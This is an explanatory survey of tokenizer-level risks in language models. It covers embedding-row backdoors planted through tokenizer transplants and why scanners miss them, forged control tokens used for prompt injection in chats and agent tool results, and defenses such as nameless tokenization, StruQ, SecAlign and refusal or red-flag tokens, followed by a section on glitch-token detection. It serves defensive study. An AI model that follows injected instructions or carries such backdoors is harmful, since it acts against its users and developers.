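Researchers put backdoors into embedding rows before tokenizer transplants became common. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) showed that changing one word's vector was enough to make a text classifier give the attacker's chosen label whenever that word appeared. The attacker didn't need the classifier's training data. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) groups such methods with RIPPLES, which also replaced the vectors of trigger words.

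Those backdoors acted in the model the attacker had edited, so anyone who tested that model with the trigger word would have seen the wrong label. In Liu and colleagues' attack, testing the donor model reveals almost nothing, because the harmful row doesn't exist until the developer's own software computes it.

### What fine-tuning, merging and scanners missed

Developers often fine-tune a model after a transplant, which might remove the planted behavior. Liu and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additions to a model's internal layers. They used three sets of training data and two receivers, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, with Ministral as the donor for both.

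Training Qwen2 on general instructions reduced the emission rate to 0.03 on prompts of the same kind, but the rate remained at 0.70 on GSM8K and 0.99 when the model continued Wikipedia passages. The same training was more effective on Qwen3, where the rate fell to 0.03 on GSM8K and 0.07 on reading questions but stayed at 0.87 on Wikipedia passages. Training on math alone protected neither model well. Fine-tuning can therefore hide the problem from a developer who tests only with prompts similar to the training data.

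This form of fine-tuning adjusted the internal layers and apparently left the planted row unchanged. Liquid AI's procedure, which trains the new rows themselves on a large amount of text, might do better, but Liu and colleagues haven't tested it.

Merging the receiver with a clean model didn't help either. The clean model has no row for the planted token, so the merging software copied the receiver's row unchanged and averaged everything else. With three merging methods and two pairs of models, the rate was still at least 0.996 on every prompt set.

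The team also ran the scanner Magikarp on the donors. It detects under-trained tokens, a different problem, by flagging rows that are unusually small or that resemble the rows of unused tokens. The planted token passed both checks on 15 of the 20 pairs and failed only the size check on the other five. That failure would be weak evidence by itself, because the check flags the smallest 1% of rows by default, which is about 2,560 entries for a vocabulary as large as Gemma's.

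A second test measured how far each row lay from the main directions in which the donor's internal vectors vary. The planted tokens scored in the middle of the normal range, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would also have rejected many legitimate tokens. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for detectors that use a single statistic, assuming the attacker can adjust that statistic freely enough.

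They therefore advise quarantining the new rows and testing the receiver's behavior before deploying it. A developer can compare how often the model emits each token before and after the transplant. A harmless transplant should cause small changes across many tokens, while a planted token stands out as one large increase. They also suggest checking whether an odd token dominates the model's predictions when the prompt is nearly empty. If one does, the developer should discard the donor's files and start again from a trusted source.

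This seems sensible, especially for a token that appears in most replies. A token that appears rarely, or only in response to one kind of prompt, would be harder to find. In *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, a summary of the project's first version, Liu, Yu and colleagues also recommend checking where vocabulary changes came from, but they say they hadn't fully evaluated any of the defenses.

The danger applies to a fairly narrow group of users. Organizations that use a publisher's model with its own tokenizer avoid it because they never transfer vocabulary between models. The experiments also assume a workflow that accepts every new embedding row automatically, as mergekit-tokensurgeon does by default, and they used models that were small by the standards of 2026.

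### Tokens added to improve safety

Other researchers have added tokens to make refusals easier to control. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on examples in which every reply began with one of two new tokens, one for refusing and one for responding. The model learned to predict the appropriate token first and then usually wrote a matching reply. Software can check the probability of the refusal token before the model writes anything else, and force a refusal if it exceeds a threshold. An operator can adjust this threshold to make the model stricter or more lenient without retraining it.

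Jain and colleagues tested the model on 1,379 queries from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should refuse for various reasons and similar ones that it should answer. Training with the two tokens raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false refusals, from 0.918 to 0.940 (a perfect score is 1). Very little of this gain came from dangerous requests, because the model already refused 99.2% of them without the tokens, compared with 99.5% with them. The larger gains were on incomplete or unanswerable questions and on harmless queries, where false refusals fell from 18.2% to 13.3%.

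Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more harmless requests. With *T* at 0.1, it refused every dangerous request but also 22.8% of the harmless ones. Separate tokens for different kinds of refusal reduced this problem. An operator could make the model stricter about two categories, and false refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

The reply doesn't always match the token before it. After the refusal token, the model refused in 1,019 cases and answered in 29. In many of those 29, it said that it had no personal opinions but then gave an informative answer. After the response token, it answered in 277 cases and refused in 46.

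In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters to produce a red-flag token at any point where a reply becomes harmful. They aimed to change the rest of the reply as little as possible. The company running the model can monitor the token's probability and block the reply before the user sees it. All three models came with unused reserved entries in their vocabularies, so the researchers used one of these for the red-flag token and didn't have to enlarge the vocabulary.

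A flag of this kind can still work after a refusal has failed. In a pre-filling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply so that it seems to have agreed already. In a sampling attack, the attacker repeats a request until the model happens to comply. Xhonneux and colleagues tried both with 159 harmful prompts and counted either a refusal or a raised flag as a successful defense. The defense nearly always succeeded on all three models, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

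The flag was less reliable against attackers who could alter the model's internal calculations. Removing the internal signal associated with refusal stopped the flag on Mistral and Phi, but not on Llama. Xhonneux and colleagues don't recommend the method when users hold the weights, since they can simply ignore the flag. This excludes much of the open-weight use in which tokenizer tampering is a concern.

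In both projects, the improvement came from fine-tuning the model to connect the token with a kind of reply. Adding the same entry to another model's vocabulary would do nothing useful without that training. Both methods also depend on who can write the token. Jain and colleagues warn that a user might try to prevent a refusal by putting the response token at the end of a prompt or the start of a reply, and say a service should not give users access to it.

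## Control tokens: when ordinary text can become a turn marker

Control tokens mark where each message in a chat begins and who sent it. Like refusal tokens, they lose their value if users can write them. By default, most chat tokenizers turn a control token's name into the real token when the name appears in ordinary text. An attacker can exploit this by getting text to the model, without altering the tokenizer, the weights or the chat template (a malicious template is a separate danger).

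### How a chat model tells speakers apart

Control tokens separate the messages in the prompt that the chat template builds. System messages contain the developer's rules, user messages contain the user's requests, and tool results contain outside material, such as a web page that an agent has opened. Training teaches the model to give system messages the most authority and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions.

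Nothing in a standard model enforces these roles, so the model can get them wrong. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who wrote a passage largely from its style, even when the control tokens around it indicate someone else. Prompt injection exploits these mistakes. The attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as an email, hoping the model will follow it. A control token can help the attacker by making the instruction look like a new message from the user or the developer.

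Each control token has a reserved ID and usually a name, which is a short string of letters and punctuation. Hugging Face's tokenizers keep these names in a table, which the software checks before it applies the merge rules. If a web page contains one of the names, the tokenizer returns the reserved ID, and the model receives the same token the template would have produced. The tokenizer could instead split the name into ordinary tokens. Both sequences decode to the same text, so a log of the conversation wouldn't show which one the model received.

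The `split_special_tokens` setting makes the tokenizer split the names of special tokens, but it is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, notes that the setting appeared in August 2023 and that many implementations still handled special tokens incorrectly a year later. He was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the default to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

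*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of flaw to early payphones. The telephone network used a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line as a control signal, so a caller could get free calls by playing the tone into the handset with a toy whistle. Telephone and database engineers eventually fixed such flaws by sending commands and data separately.

### The audit of 256 tokenizers

In September 2026, the audit *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) measured how common the flaw is. The team started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub. Of these, 120 had no chat template and 24 had tokenizers that wouldn't load without running the repository's own code, which left 256. The team ran each template on sample conversations to see which reserved IDs it produced. They then put the names of those tokens in a user message, in several forms,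 and checked whether the text produced the same IDs.

All 256 tokenizers turned at least one control token's name into its reserved ID. In 99.6% of them, this also happened through the function that applies the chat template, which Willison had hoped would handle the problem. With `split_special_tokens` on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still converted at least one name.

The setting fails because it affects only tokens that the publisher has registered as special. Publishers can also add tokens without registering them as special, and 56.2% of the models had at least one such control token. These were most often markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Yang and colleagues don't explain why publishers don't register these tokens as special. One possible reason is that Hugging Face's software can omit special tokens when it decodes a reply, but a program that runs tools needs to find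 the markers in that text.

| Publisher | Tokenizers | Still convert names with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| NVIDIA | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |
| All others | 132 | 50.8% |

Several of these groups are so small that one model would change the figure a lot. Qwen's models make up about a third of the failures. The audit also counts every repository separately, although many share a tokenizer. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found only 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most downloaded chat models. The setting missed the tool markers in 33 of these configurations (about half), which account for 255 of the models (nearly two thirds).

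These figures apply to models that people run themselves. A hosted service may reject messages that contain reserved names, but vLLM, a common program for serving open-weight models, doesn't by default. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that vLLM passed reserved names in both user messages and tool results to the model as reserved IDs.

### Control entries that no text can name

Yang and colleagues propose taking the names away. In nameless tokenization, a control token keeps its reserved ID and its embedding row, but the encoder that processes messages has no string for it. A separate part of the software inserts the ID wherever the template calls for it. If *C* is the set of reserved IDs and τ is the encoder for messages, then for every text σ

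τ(σ) ∩ *C* = ∅

Nameless tokenization doesn't depend on a list of forbidden strings, so an unusual spelling can't get around it. The team tried 16,415 variations on control-token names, changing case, spacing and Unicode characters. Without a defense, 27.3% of them produced a reserved ID. With `split_special_tokens` on, 5.1% still did, and with nameless tokenization, none did.

*Control Tokens*, a guide from the French AI company Mistral, describes an earlier version of the idea. Mistral's first tokenizer treated the markers as ordinary text. In its later tokenizers, the markers exist only as IDs, and the software encodes each message separately. Yang and colleagues' method does the same for other publishers' models without retraining them. It can also help with Mistral's own models, since Ministral 3 accepted typed markers when Yang and colleagues loaded it with a standard tokenizer.

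Removing the table of names isn't always enough. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found that Kimi-K2 keeps five tool markers in its main vocabulary, where ordinary encoding can still produce them, so they had to exclude those five IDs explicitly. They also warn against skipping the table by calling the byte-pair encoder directly. Doing so seems to work on simple English text, but it drops leading spaces and some accents and returns nothing for an emoji.

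Nameless tokenization barely affected accuracy on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues tested five models on 296 items from three standard tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. On every item without an attack, nameless tokenization produced the same token IDs as standard tokenization. Average accuracy was 88.9% with nameless tokenization and 89.1% with standard tokenization, and the difference came from one model whose results vary slightly between runs.

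The benefit was greatest on text that contains markers, such as a log of another chatbot's conversation. The team wrote 200 questions in which a model had to copy such text, name the first marker, count the markers or redact them. Accuracy rose from 8.5% with standard tokenization to 59.9%. The standard score was low partly because a model that copies a marker emits a real control token, which can end its reply.

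Filters that remove or disguise the names did much worse overall than nameless tokenization. Deleting the names gave 2.2%, replacing them with a placeholder gave 23.0%, and substituting similar-looking characters gave 24.1%. On redaction, however, the placeholder and similar-character filters did better than nameless tokenization, at 50.0% and 47.6% compared with 41.6%. The test used synthetic text, so it doesn't show how often real users would run into the problem.

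### Whether the ID or its appearance persuades the model

Blocking reserved IDs will stop an attack only if the model responds to the ID itself and not to text that looks like a marker. To distinguish these cases, Yang and colleagues appended to each of the 296 items an instruction to print a fixed string, and varied only what came before that instruction.

With no marker, the models followed the instruction 62.4% of the time on average. The rate rose to 92.8% with genuine marker names split into ordinary tokens, and to 99.9% with reserved IDs. The marker's appearance therefore added 30.4 points, and the reserved ID added only another 7.1. Misspelled markers, which never had a reserved ID, had a rate of 93.0%, about the same as the split names. The models seem to have responded to anything that looked like the start of a new message.

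However, the ID could not raise such high rates by much. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, followed the plain instruction 98.0% of the time. Ministral followed it only 3.0% of the time, and the ID added 32.8 points. A second instruction with different wording produced smaller effects: 7.0 points for appearance and slightly below zero for the ID.

Zhan and colleagues found a much larger effect in agents. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool result contains an instruction to call another tool, and counted an attack as successful if the model made the call. Each prompt had two versions with the same text, one with reserved IDs and one with the marker names split. Splitting a name adds tokens, so they also split some ordinary words in the first version to make the lengths equal. The table gives success rates for instructions to call a harmful tool.

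| Model | Role labels in plain words | Marker names split | Reserved IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% |

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and using reserved IDs made a difference of 0.3 points in Yang and colleagues' study and 58 points in the InjecAgent study. The position of the instruction probably explains most of the gap. Yang and colleagues put it in the user's message, which a model normally follows anyway. In InjecAgent it was in a tool result, and the reserved IDs made it look like a system message.

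Qwen3-8B is the exception in the table. When Zhan and colleagues turned off its reasoning, the ID's effect grew from 8 to 50 points, so the model had apparently been recognizing the split markers by reasoning about the text.

They also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning made each model respond more strongly to reserved markers. They attribute this to the markers appearing during tuning only where a new message begins, so their vectors come to signal a new message. Some ordinary tokens have similar vectors and can give nearly the same signal. When they let an attacker search for replacement tokens without reserved IDs, the attack success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended rate.

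### When blocking the ID helps, and when it backfires

Reserved IDs matter more when the system message tells the model to ignore instructions in the user's message. Yang and colleagues added a sentence that did this and described the user's message as data. Llama-3.1-8B then followed the plain instruction only 4.1% of the time, and Ministral never followed it. A forged user message with reserved IDs still succeeded 98.3% of the time on Llama and 99.0% on Ministral. Nameless tokenization cut these rates to 50.0% and 23.3%.

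The other three models benefited less. The warning alone protected Gemma-4-31B almost completely, and GPT-OSS-20B ignored the warning whether or not the markers had reserved IDs. On Qwen3.8-27B, the forged message was less effective than the plain instruction, and removing the reserved ID lowered the forged message's success rate only from 45.9% to 41.2%.

Without the warning, forged tool results succeeded 33.1% of the time with reserved IDs and 7.4% of the time without them. These averages cover only two models, since the other three templates have no tool role, and nearly all of the difference came from Qwen3.8-27B. Including the warning in the system message cut that model's rate from 53.4% to 0.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that nothing leads a model to treat text as a tool result unless reserved IDs mark it as one. This dependence on reserved IDs makes the gap in `split_special_tokens`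 more serious, because the markers it misses are mostly those that agents use.

Forged system messages gave the opposite result. With the ordinary system message, nameless tokenization raised their average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. It also rose on Gemma and Ministral, but it fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8-27B.

Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to the injected text staying inside the user's message instead of forming a separate system message. Several models evidently followed it more often there. The three filters also raised the average, to between 59.7% and 64.5%, so the increase isn't unique to nameless tokenization. The injected instruction was harmless, so the test doesn't show whether a model would follow a harmful one as often.

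### Training models to separate instructions from data

Other researchers train the model to ignore instructions that appear in the data. In StruQ, the developer supplies the instructions and the data separately. The software puts reserved tokens between them and deletes the names of those tokens from the data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of normal examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data. The correct answers in the second group did not follow the extra instruction.

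The success rate of handwritten attacks fell from as much as 96% to 2% or less. Markers that differed slightly from the real ones succeeded at most 1% of the time, because the models had been trained to treat only the reserved tokens as markers. Attacks that a computer optimized for each prompt were harder to stop. The strongest, which requires access to the model's weights, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

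*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model to prefer an answer to the developer's instruction over an answer to an instruction injected into the same prompt. The method keeps StruQ's reserved delimiters and filter, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025). *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts the method for agents by varying where the injected instruction appears and using the model's own answers as training examples.

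Preference training can make a model ignore text it should process. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, put questions into documents and asked models to translate or edit the documents, or to list or count things mentioned in them. A model should process such a question like the rest of the document and not answer it. Two Llama models with SecAlign avoided answering 99.3% of the time but kept the question's content in only 71.0% and 73.9% of cases. Without SecAlign, the larger model kept the content in 96.5% of cases but avoided answering in only 47.8%. None of the 48 configurations did well on both measures.

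Training can also make a model refuse too often. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for teaching models to rank instructions by their source, includes tasks meant to prevent this. A model trained without those tasks refused significantly more.

Newer methods give the model a separate signal for each token's role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed amount, so the same word has one vector in an instruction and another in a document. An older method, ISE, adds a learned vector instead. In both methods, the software labels which tokens are data, so a document can't change its own label. ASIDE lowered the average success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 14.7% to 4.9%, even though its training included no attacks.

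In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) learn how much information each attention head, which carries information between tokens, should take from untrusted text. They don't change the embeddings. They trained another model to write attacks against GPT-OSS-20B. The attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time without a defense, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the new method. An attacker with access to the weights could still reach 50%, but needed about three times as much computing power.

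Nameless tokenization guarantees that no message can produce a reserved ID. It doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore an injected instruction, and it has no effect on injected instructions written in plain language. Training also addresses plain-language instructions, but its protection is measured as a success rate, and a better attack may overcome it. ASIDE and Heads of Security guarantee where the role labels come from, but the model's response to those labels is still learned.

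The tokenizer still matters even with training. Chen and colleagues note that StruQ would be vulnerable to its own delimiters without the filter. Nameless tokenization might replace that filter without deleting any text, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds of defense don't always combine well. They tested three versions of one model that differ only in how they separate instructions from data. Each cell gives the result with standard tokenization, then with nameless tokenization.

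| Measure | No separation | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1%, 86.1% | 85.1%, 85.5% | 74.7%, 74.7% |
| Success of a plain instruction | 7.4%, 7.4% | 15.5%, 15.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Success of a forged user message | 61.1%, 60.8% | 26.0%, 2.0% | 0%, 0.3% |
| Success of a forged system message | 98.0%, 66.6% | 20.6%, 63.2% | 0%, 0% |

ASIDE by itself stopped nearly every attack but was 11.4 points less accurate than the model with no separation. Zverev and colleagues had found no such loss on their own benchmarks. Shilov and colleagues also found that ASIDE worked poorly with tools, completing only 10% of tasks on one agent benchmark. With ISE, nameless tokenization stopped nearly all forged user messages from working but tripled the success rate of forged system messages, so a developer would need to test the combination on each model before relying on it.

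## Under-trained tokens: how they arise and how they are found

A control token affects a model because training has given its embedding row a meaning. Some vocabulary entries get almost no training, usually by accident, and are called under-trained tokens. When one appears in a prompt, the model looks up an embedding row that training has barely changed, and it may misread the text or fail to repeat it. Researchers call a token that triggers such behavior a glitch token. Most glitch tokens are probably under-trained, but researchers test for the two in different ways, and the choice of test can change the count about fortyfold.

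### The discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp"

In early 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described the best-known examples, a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens while clustering the embedding rows of GPT-2 and GPT-J. As they explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, the same odd strings kept turning up nearest to the clusters' centers and to the average of all 50,257 rows. One of them was " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space.

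Some prompts containing these tokens drew insults from the model. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give varying answers at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and should return the same answer every time. When users asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it reliably answered "distribute", according to a post in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023). OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT by February 14, 2023.

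A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to a list of usernames. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, describes a similar case in which GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The token may come from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum for counting.

### Why training misses some entries

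Any string that is frequent enough in the tokenizer's training data gets a vocabulary entry. If the model then trains on different text, the entry may hardly ever appear in it. This would explain the usernames, which were probably common in the tokenizer's data but rare in the training data of later models.

A string can get a vocabulary entry even if it is common in only a few documents. The StarCoder2 project published its tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace several under-trained tokens to single files. One Java file repeated a long run of placeholder Latin, and another file listed Swiss German words for a word game. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can add to the count of a token pair.

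Differences in how developers clean the two datasets can have the same effect. In GPT-2, the entries for the tab and the carriage return (an old line-ending character) appear untrained, which suggests that the training text lacked those characters. The Yi model has odd entries such as "nConsequently", possibly because someone processed line breaks incorrectly before training the tokenizer.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves unused entries when the datasets match. In the toy vocabulary described earlier, the first three merges create "es", "est" and "est·". Every "es" in that corpus ends up inside "est·", so the tokenized corpus contains neither "es" nor "est". The same happens to "lo", which always becomes "low", and to the single letters "l", "o", "s" and "t". Seven of the sixteen entries would therefore get no training as input, although a new text could still produce them. In GPT-2's vocabulary,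 " TheNitrome" is left over from " TheNitromeFan" in the same way.

Unused bytes are another source of under-trained tokens. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses only 243 of the 256 possible byte values, so a tokenizer with an entry for every byte has 13 entries that valid text never uses. Some tokenizers also have byte entries for ordinary characters that already have their own entries.

Publishers reserve other entries so that developers can fine-tune a model without enlarging its vocabulary. Jamba, for example, has 1,542 untrained special tokens. Land and Bartolo found that some reserved entries had nevertheless been trained. They think the training data included code and guides about language models that contained the tokens' names, which the tokenizer converted to reserved IDs as described in the previous section.

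Finally, some entries are unreachable, meaning the encoder never produces them from any text, so they mostly waste space. The Command R models, for example, have more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that are unreachable.

### How Land and Bartolo detect them

Land and Bartolo's 2024 method analyzes the tokenizer, ranks its entries by how under-trained they look, and tests the most suspicious ones on the model.

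The first step applies the round-trip test described earlier to each ID *i*. If τ(κ(*i*)) doesn't return *i*, the entry is unreachable. The method sets aside unreachable entries and entries that represent only part of a character, because it is hard to generate test prompts for them automatically.

The ranking depends on how training changes the rows. Suppose the model has computed the final vector *h* and gives each entry the probability *p*ᵢ. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 for the correct next token and 0 for every other entry. The gradient of the training loss *L* with respect to the output row *u*ᵢ is

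∂*L*/∂*u*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *h*

Training moves each row in the opposite direction to its gradient. For an entry that is never the correct answer, *y*ᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes its row away from *h*. All such rows get similar pushes and end up pointing in roughly the same direction. The method therefore takes a set *R* of entries known to be unused, averages their output rows, and measures the cosine distance of every other row from that average:

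*u*_ref = (1/|*R*|) Σ *u*ᵢ, summed over all *i* in *R*

*C*ᵢ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*_ref) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*_ref‖)

A distance near 0 means a row points in the same direction as the unused rows and is probably under-trained. Rows in this direction give their tokens very low scores, whatever the prompt. This fits McCormick's (2025) observation that GPT-2 has a strong built-in bias against predicting " SolidGoldMagikarp".

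Input rows change differently. If a token is absent from the text in a training step, the loss has no gradient for its input row. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, a row *e*ᵢ that never appears has been multiplied by about (1 − ηλ)ⁿ after *n* steps, so its length approaches zero. Without weight decay, it keeps its starting value, which is usually small. The second indicator is therefore the row's length, or norm:

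‖*e*ᵢ‖ = √(Σₖ *e*ᵢₖ²)

The norm works only if the model has separate input and output matrices (untied embeddings). When one matrix is used for both, each row also gets the output updates described above, even if its token never appears in the text, so the row doesn't simply shrink. Land and Bartolo use the cosine distance for models with tied embeddings and the norm for the others.

Each indicator has a weakness. To compute the cosine distance, someone has to choose a set of entries known to be unused. The norm depends on details of training that publishers often don't document. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no weight decay on its embeddings, so the norm didn't work and only the output rows were useful. The norm probably also misses tokens like the one that marks the start of a text, which the model reads constantly but never has to predict.

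The last step tests the 2% of entries that look most under-trained. It uses three prompts that make a normal token very easy for the model to predict next, two of them by repeating the token many times. An entry is confirmed as under-trained if the model assigns it a probability below 1% in all three.

### Checking the method against training data

OLMo's developers shared its training data, so Land and Bartolo could check the indicators for OLMo v1.7 against how often each token appeared in it. The correlation was strong across the whole range of frequencies.

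They also ran the prompt test on all 49,575 suitable entries and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the top 2%, or 993 entries, found 175 of those 191 tokens (about 92%) with a fiftieth of the tests. About one in six of the top candidates failed the test, compared with about one in 3,000 of the rest.

This is good evidence for the method on OLMo, but the 2% limit doesn't suit every model. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the candidates failed the test, so the cutoff probably excluded many more that would have failed. The prompt test can also be wrong about individual tokens. A model that translates everything into English may fail to repeat a foreign word it knows well, and a token that passes may still cause trouble in ordinary prompts.

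The next table groups some of the results by tokenizer. The last column gives the confirmed tokens as a share of the whole vocabulary. (For OLMo, it uses the 175 above, although the paper's overview of all models lists 178.)

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 | 0.20% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 | 0.40% |
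| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 | 0.02% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 175 of 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 8B | 556 of 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen | Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.62% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 of 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 of 5,117 | 0.31% |

The first five rows support the explanation that mismatched data is the main cause. GPT-NeoX's developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, and the model has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different training data and has many more. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself.

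The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but the smaller one has four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo don't explain this difference, which means that one can't tell from a tokenizer file alone how many of its entries a given model handles badly.

Outside researchers can't inspect the weights of closed models, so they tested each model by prompting it to reformat a list of strings and copy each one exactly. The strings came from open models with the same tokenizer or from published tokenizer files. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. Claude 2.1 failed on some, but the Claude 3 models didn't fail on any.

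### Why one count is forty times another

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) define glitch tokens much more broadly in *GlitchPatch*, a method for repairing them. They ask a model to repeat each vocabulary entry, spell it and count its characters, and they class the entry as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. By this definition, Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 glitch tokens and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451.

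The table compares the two definitions and shows how the broader count grows with each test. The first row is for Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size as Llama 3.1 8B.

| Definition | Llama 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo's indicator and prompt test | 556 (0.43%) | No figure |
| Fails repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Fails repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
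| Fails repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

The spelling and length tests account for only a small part of the fortyfold difference, since they roughly double Llama's count. The repetition test alone gives 21 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo confirmed.

Part of this gap comes from which entries each team tested. Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2% of Llama 3's entries, so they couldn't have confirmed more than 2,540, while Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary. The teams also defined failure differently. If a model gives the right token a probability of 5% and another token 60%, Land and Bartolo wouldn't count the right token as under-trained, because 5% is above their 1% limit. In Tang and colleagues' test, the model would print the wrong token and fail. Land and Bartolo's prompts also make copying easier, because two of the three show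 the token many times. The models differ slightly too, since the newer study used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1.

The spelling and length tests measure a model's skill as well as its training on a token. A model receives a word as one ID, without its letters, so it may miscount the characters of a token it otherwise uses correctly. About a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's glitch tokens fail only the length test. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes that test, which suggests the failures come more from particular tokens than from a general inability to count. However, Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same vocabulary, has only 15,878 glitch tokens. Tokens that fail only spelling or length account for nearly three quarters of the drop from the 8B model, as one would expect if larger models are better at these tasks.

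Land and Bartolo's definition is better for finding entries that training missed. A developer can use it to correct a tokenizer or to decide which entries to filter from a model's input. A developer can also apply it to a small trial model before the main training run to check for mistakes in the training data.

The broader definition is more useful to someone who runs a finished model and wants to know which strings it may get wrong. The name "fortawesome" is a library of icons, but a model that received it as one token described a game about building forts. The model answered correctly when the name was written as "fort awesome". An error like this could matter in a product name or a database field, whatever caused it. Neither count shows how many tokens are dangerous. Finding that out requires testing how the model replies to harmful requests.

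### Other ways to find glitch tokens

Later detectors look for different signs. GlitchHunter (2024) came out of a study of seven models and 182,517 tokens. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), it builds a graph of the tokens' embeddings, looks for unusually dense clusters, and tests the tokens in them. This automates a search similar to the one that led to Rumbelow and Watkins's discovery.

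GlitchProber (2024) detects glitch tokens by examining the model while it runs. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these tokens produce unusual attention patterns and unusual values in the middle layers, which GlitchProber can recognize.

GlitchMiner searches for tokens that leave the model very uncertain about what comes next. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

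*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that raise the entropy, so it doesn't depend on glitch tokens having a particular kind of embedding. This may help when weight decay or tied embeddings make the norm unreliable. All three detectors need access to the model's weights or internal calculations, so outsiders can't apply them directly to closed models.

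Detectors also have to distinguish under-trained tokens from tokens that are merely strange. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* reports groups of ethically concerning words in Qwen2.5-1.5B's vocabulary that seem to have appeared too often in training. An under-trained token may be harmless, and the planted tokens described earlier passed most checks for under-training.

### Reports from GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

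Tang and colleagues found what they define as glitch tokens in all ten open-weight models they tested, including the 2026 models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. They also say the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one source for each. The sources differ a lot in strength, and only the GPT-5 source clearly concerns glitch tokens.

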